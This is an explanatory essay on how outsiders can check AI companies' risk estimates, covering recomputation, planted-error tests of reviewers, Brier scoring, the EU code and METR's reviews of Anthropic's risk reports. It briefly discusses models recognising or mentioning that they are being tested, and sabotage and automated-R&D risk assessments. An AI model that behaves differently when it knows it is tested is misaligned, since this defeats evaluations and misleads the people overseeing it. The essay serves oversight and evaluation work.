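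A chief executive has the authority to refuse an adjustment and probably didn't build the estimate, so these arrangements can satisfy the approval requirement. But the same person answers for the cost of a delayed release. This conflict matters more as assessments rely more on overall judgement. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi observes that companies increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe.

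The NRC's rule that a deviation changes the response but not the column suggests a remedy. A company could give authority over the estimate to someone who reports to the board and has no responsibility for releases, while the chief executive still decides on releases. If the chief executive chose to go ahead despite an estimate of 6.8%, the company would have to record the decision and the reasons, and the estimate would stay at 6.8%.

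## How revisions are checked

An estimate can be wrong even if nobody is allowed to overwrite it, and others may notice the error before the people who produced it do. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, score forecasts against what happened, and examine the company's evidence.

### Recomputing the estimate

Recomputation works only if the team writes down its rules before the readings arrive. In the cyber example, a file dated January would contain the starting estimate of 2%, a ratio for every possible result of A, B and C, the formula and the testing schedule. Once the readings are in, an outsider puts them through the formula and compares her answer with the published one. She then checks the adjustment records to see what each expert adjustment changed, and repeats the calculation without it.

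Suppose the team publishes an estimate of 4.7% after two adjustments. It has raised C's ratio from 0.8 to 1 because the model recognised the safeguard test. It has also cut A's ratio from 3 to 2 because the testers spent far more on computing than the experts had assumed. The outsider gets these results:

| Adjustments included | Combined ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88 | 5.6% |
| C only | 3.6 | 6.8% |
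| A only | 1.92 | 3.8% |
| A and C | 2.4 | 4.7% |

The change to A alone cuts the estimate by almost a third, but the correction to C offsets part of that fall. The team could still call its changes minor, because the published figure is less than one point below the mechanical result. The outsider now knows to check the evidence for changing A most closely.

The date on the file matters because a team that can choose A's ratio after seeing the pass can choose the final estimate. To prove the date, the team could publish the file in January or lodge it with a regulator. If the contents are confidential, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if any character changes. When the team releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. A dishonest team could still publish hashes of ten files with different weights and release only the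 file it likes, so the outsider has to know how many files the team lodged.

The file must also fix how many times the team will run each test. Suppose the safeguards hold in C with a probability of 0.6 if an incident is coming and 0.75 if not, a ratio of 0.8. If the company runs the test three times and reports only the best result, the probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.98 (assuming the runs are independent), and the true ratio is 0.95. An outsider who knew of only one run would confirm the ratio of 0.8, even though the reading should barely change the estimate.

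A revision can also be calculated correctly from an input that doesn't describe the real system. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A safeguard test on the ordinary service could have given a good result throughout that period, and an outsider could have reproduced the resulting estimate exactly. The gap became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

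### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A company can learn whether its reviewers notice bad inputs by giving them some. SaferAI tried this on one of the cybersecurity experts who reviewed its baselines. Murray and colleagues sent him a scenario about ransomware attacks on small companies, in which they had falsified three of the 12 probabilities and rewritten the reasons to match. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values but told him nothing else. He objected to all three:

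| Stage of the attack | Team's best guess | Planted value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The result is encouraging, but three errors and one reviewer are very little evidence. A reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. Reviewers would have to catch 29 out of 29 errors to rule out a catch rate below 90% with the same confidence.

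Murray and colleagues published his comments on the three false values but not on the nine genuine ones, so readers can't tell how often he objects to genuine values. A reviewer who objected to six of the 12 values at random would object to all three false ones 9% of the time, and one who objected to every value would always do so. His comment on administrator rights is especially hard to interpret, because he might also have thought 70% was a little high.

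The warning probably made him more suspicious than he would be in a routine review. The errors were also large. Even the smallest, from 70% to 90%, multiplied the odds by almost four. The fault in indicator C changed a ratio by a factor of only 1.25, and nobody knows whether he would have noticed an error that small.

The experiment illustrates why reviewers should check inputs as well as totals. Two of the planted errors made the attack look easier and one made it look harder, so they partly offset each other. Multiplying the best guesses for these three stages gives 0.32 with the team's values and 0.19 with the false ones. A reviewer who would immediately reject the 25% input might still find a total that is 40% too low plausible.

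A better test would plant errors of different sizes and use several reviewers, without warning anyone about a particular scenario. It could also roughly estimate how many genuine errors remain. If reviewers catch 20 of 25 planted errors and find eight genuine ones, their catch rate is 80%, so about two genuine errors probably remain. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone used the risk estimate.

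That count relies on genuine errors being as easy to spot as planted ones, which is doubtful. The team plants a number it believes is wrong, but a genuine error is often something both the team and the reviewer believe. For example, if everyone assumes that attackers will use the model under test, no one will object when the scenario leaves out other models.

### Scoring forecasts with the Brier score

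Outcomes can expose an error that everyone shares. The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the scores are averaged over many questions. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. To score expert adjustments, the team keeps the mechanical forecast for each question beside the adjusted one. Here is an invented example with short-run questions:

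| Question | Mechanical forecast | Adjusted forecast | Outcome | Mechanical score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new model score above 90% on A by March? | 70% | 85% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Will AI-assisted break-ins exceed 50 in April? | 40% | 20% | No | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Will testers defeat the safeguards in May? | 30% | 50% | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Will an open model pass B by June? | 60% | 75% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.06 |
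| Will an AI agent break into a company unprompted by July? | 20% | 10% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.23** | **0.24** |

The expert improved three of the five forecasts, but her average is slightly worse than the formula's because she gave only a 10% chance to something that happened. Without the last question, her average would be 0.09 and the formula's 0.13. Which looks better depends on one outcome, so five questions are too few for the team to draw any conclusion.

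The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. But for rare events, the average penalty for a wrong forecast can be small compared with the effect of a single incident. If the true probability is 6%, a forecaster who says 2% does worse than one who says 6% by an average of only 0.04², or 0.0016, per question. A single incident changes the gap between their scores by 50 times as much.

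Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a major cyber incident at 2% and another puts it at 6%. After a year without an incident, they score 0.0004 and 0.0036, so the lower forecast wins. After a year with one, they score 0.96 and 0.88, so the higher forecast wins. The most likely record over a few years is one with no incidents, whichever expert is right:

| Years | Chance of no incident if the risk is 2% | Chance of no incident if the risk is 6% | How far a record with no incident favours 2% |
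|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 36% | 5% | 8 times |

Even if the true risk is 6%, the 2% forecast will score better after ten years more often than not. It would take about 240 independent outcomes to tell the 2% and 6% forecasts apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction.

A team can collect outcomes faster by scoring its forecasts of many different events. If it rated 240 events at 2% and 14 of them happen, its low probabilities are too low. This can reveal a general bias but, as with ForecastBench, it can't show that a forecast of catastrophe is right.

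### Comparing predicted and observed losses

Risk models that predict losses can fail more visibly. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times the damage that would occur without AI. If harm figures compiled the same way each year show no effect, that is strong evidence against the model, and its makers should review its inputs and structure.

Incomplete records can be used to check a predicted tenfold rise in losses, provided that the share of losses reported stays the same. If victims report a fifth of their losses and true losses rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, reported losses rise from $200 million to $2 billion, which is also a tenfold increase. A predicted rise of 20% would be much harder to test, because a small change in the share reported could hide it or produce a false one.

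Even when losses rise as predicted, the cause may be something other than AI, such as more criminals or a fall in the price of stolen passwords. Murray and colleagues point out that AI capabilities and attack figures are changing at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of AI. They advise anyone attempting this to record the best open and closed models at each date, since the two allow different uses.

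They expect uplift studies to give less noisy feedback. Before a study begins, SaferAI could publish the effect its risk model predicts, then compare it with the measured difference between people with and without AI. Because the researchers control who gets the AI, it is clearer whether AI caused the difference. However, an uplift study usually covers only part of an attack.

Observed losses are least useful for checking estimates of rare, severe harms, which matter most. An attack that would cost $1 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year adds $20 million to expected annual harm, but in 98% of years the observed loss is zero. Someone who compared one of those years with the $20 million estimate would wrongly conclude that the risk model was too pessimistic.

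### What the EU code requires

Recomputation and scoring both depend on companies handing over enough information. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what the EU expects of them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

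| Subject | What a company must do | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk | A word such as "moderate" is enough |
| Justification | Explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, and name foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would fail | The company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk |
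| Updates to the model report | Keep the report current, with a new version at least every six months for its most capable models unless an exception applies | The company judges whether events have undermined its justification |
| External evaluation | Have qualified outsiders test the model, and give independent evaluators free access after release | Exemptions cover models that are similar to a safe one, and outside tests before release when a company can't find qualified evaluators |
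| Forecasts of risk tiers | Estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far | A range of dates without a probability is enough |

The forecasts could be the most useful of these for checking a company's judgement. A risk tier is a level of danger that the company defines mainly by capabilities, and the code requires it to be measurable. If a company gives a 70% chance that it will reach the next tier by June 2027, the AI Office can calculate a Brier score then. If it says "between six months and three years", the Office can't score the forecast, and the range is so wide that it will probably turn out right. Companies may also use forecasts they make jointly with competitors, which could be more accurate but would make it harder to tell which company has good judgement.

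The code already requires each company to add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company that kept its mechanical and adjusted forecasts could use their scores to justify the size of the margin, but it would have no scores to use if it had only rated every risk "moderate".

The code also helps outsiders check the inputs. For each relevant test, the company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. If the model mentions being tested in half of all samples, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will show it. If the model mentions it in a tenth of all samples, the chance is 41%. The Office can ask for more samples, and would need 29 in total to raise the chance in the second case to 95%.

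After release, independent evaluators must get free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that last version lets them separate what the model can do from what its filters block, as the testers did with C. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

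The code's signatories meet in a taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use and behaviour of models could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information could complement tests before release and reveal faults that those tests can't, such as traffic that never passes through a filter.

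The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. The Commission could then demand the evidence behind a rating of "moderate", even though the code lets a company report only that word.

### What twelve companies promise

Companies' own policies promise much less checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which SaferAI assessed twelve of them, gave overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The assessment has 65 weighted criteria in four areas. In this table, the right-hand column gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

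| Area | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, including continuous monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Monitoring is part of risk treatment, where even the best practices combined score only slightly above half. A policy with alert thresholds like Google DeepMind's scored 50% for how it tracks risk. Independent checks inside companies are even rarer. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

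SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. If a company doesn't publish a log of changes and its reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or merely weakens its commitments. The EU code requires such a log, with a version number and date, whenever a company updates its safety framework.

The scores measure only what companies have written, so a company with a careful audit team could score zero if its policy doesn't mention the team. SaferAI also based its criteria on a risk management framework that one of the assessment's authors had helped to propose, so a company with a different but sound approach might score badly. But SaferAI published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can check it.

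Legal penalties could make the policies vaguer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier for the company than a promise to act "as appropriate". A regulator could reduce this incentive by specifying what the policies must contain, as the EU code does.

### What METR disputed in Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers with access to internal evidence have publicly challenged a company's reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Because its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion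 but found the evidence inadequate.

The most important survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people give any percentage.

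Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so it could not correct answers that were too low.

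The follow-up also led to a counting error. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR (2026) published its original review, which treats the error as a significant issue, alongside an updated version that anticipates Anthropic's correction. An outsider could have found this error by recounting the raw answers, but recounting wouldn't have revealed that the question was too crude.

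METR also disputed Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. METR thought Anthropic needed to address that possibility as well.

METR agreed that the risk was very low mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. This evidence is a good reason to accept the conclusion for Opus 4.6, but similar evidence would not exist for a new model that nobody outside the company had used. METR also began its review in March and did not publish it until May, and its findings did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

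### A later review and what the public could see

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the dispute was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures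 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, so a check for factual errors might not have flagged it. METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3, and a reader deciding whether a threshold is close needs to know whether the estimate is nearer 1.3 or 2.

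METR could find this only because it had seen the private version. For its wider study of research at Anthropic, it interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over a period of about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's report on that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

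Those redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, so readers lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the evidence were clear.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in March, it judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they were material. The last test is the most useful for a revised estimate. A company can hide the name of a training technique without affecting the estimate, but if it hides the indicator reading that moved the estimate from 2% to 5.8%, nobody outside the company can check the change.

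Anthropic's concern about helping competitors speed up is a reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but it doesn't require a single reviewer. A second group could examine the same material under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own estimate without seeing METR's. The company could also release redacted readings after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. Regulators could also review the evidence, since the EU code gives the AI Office unredacted access to companies' safety frameworks and protects the confidentiality of what companies submit.

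### How independent the reviewers are

METR accepts donations but no payment for its reviews. NDTV reports that the companies it evaluates give it model access and free usage, which it also needs for its other research. A company that disliked a review could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing these. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, as saying that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which supports his claim but doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release.

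The terms of a review can also limit its independence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report. It did not veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact a review but not block it. Otherwise, a company could block unfavourable reviews, and readers would overestimate how often reviewers agree with it.

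It also matters who asks for the review. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was authorised to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR did its work at Anthropic's invitation. A company that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient one or limit the review to sections it expects to defend easily. It would lose that option if a regulator, or a trust that used its power, made the choice instead.

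Stricter rules on independence would worsen the shortage of reviewers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company would rule out Barnes and many others who know where to look for errors. Reviewers could instead disclose past employment and financial interests, and not review reports by their former employers for a few years. The EU code exempts companies from outside testing if they can't find qualified evaluators, so with fewer reviewers, companies can more often release models without an outside test.
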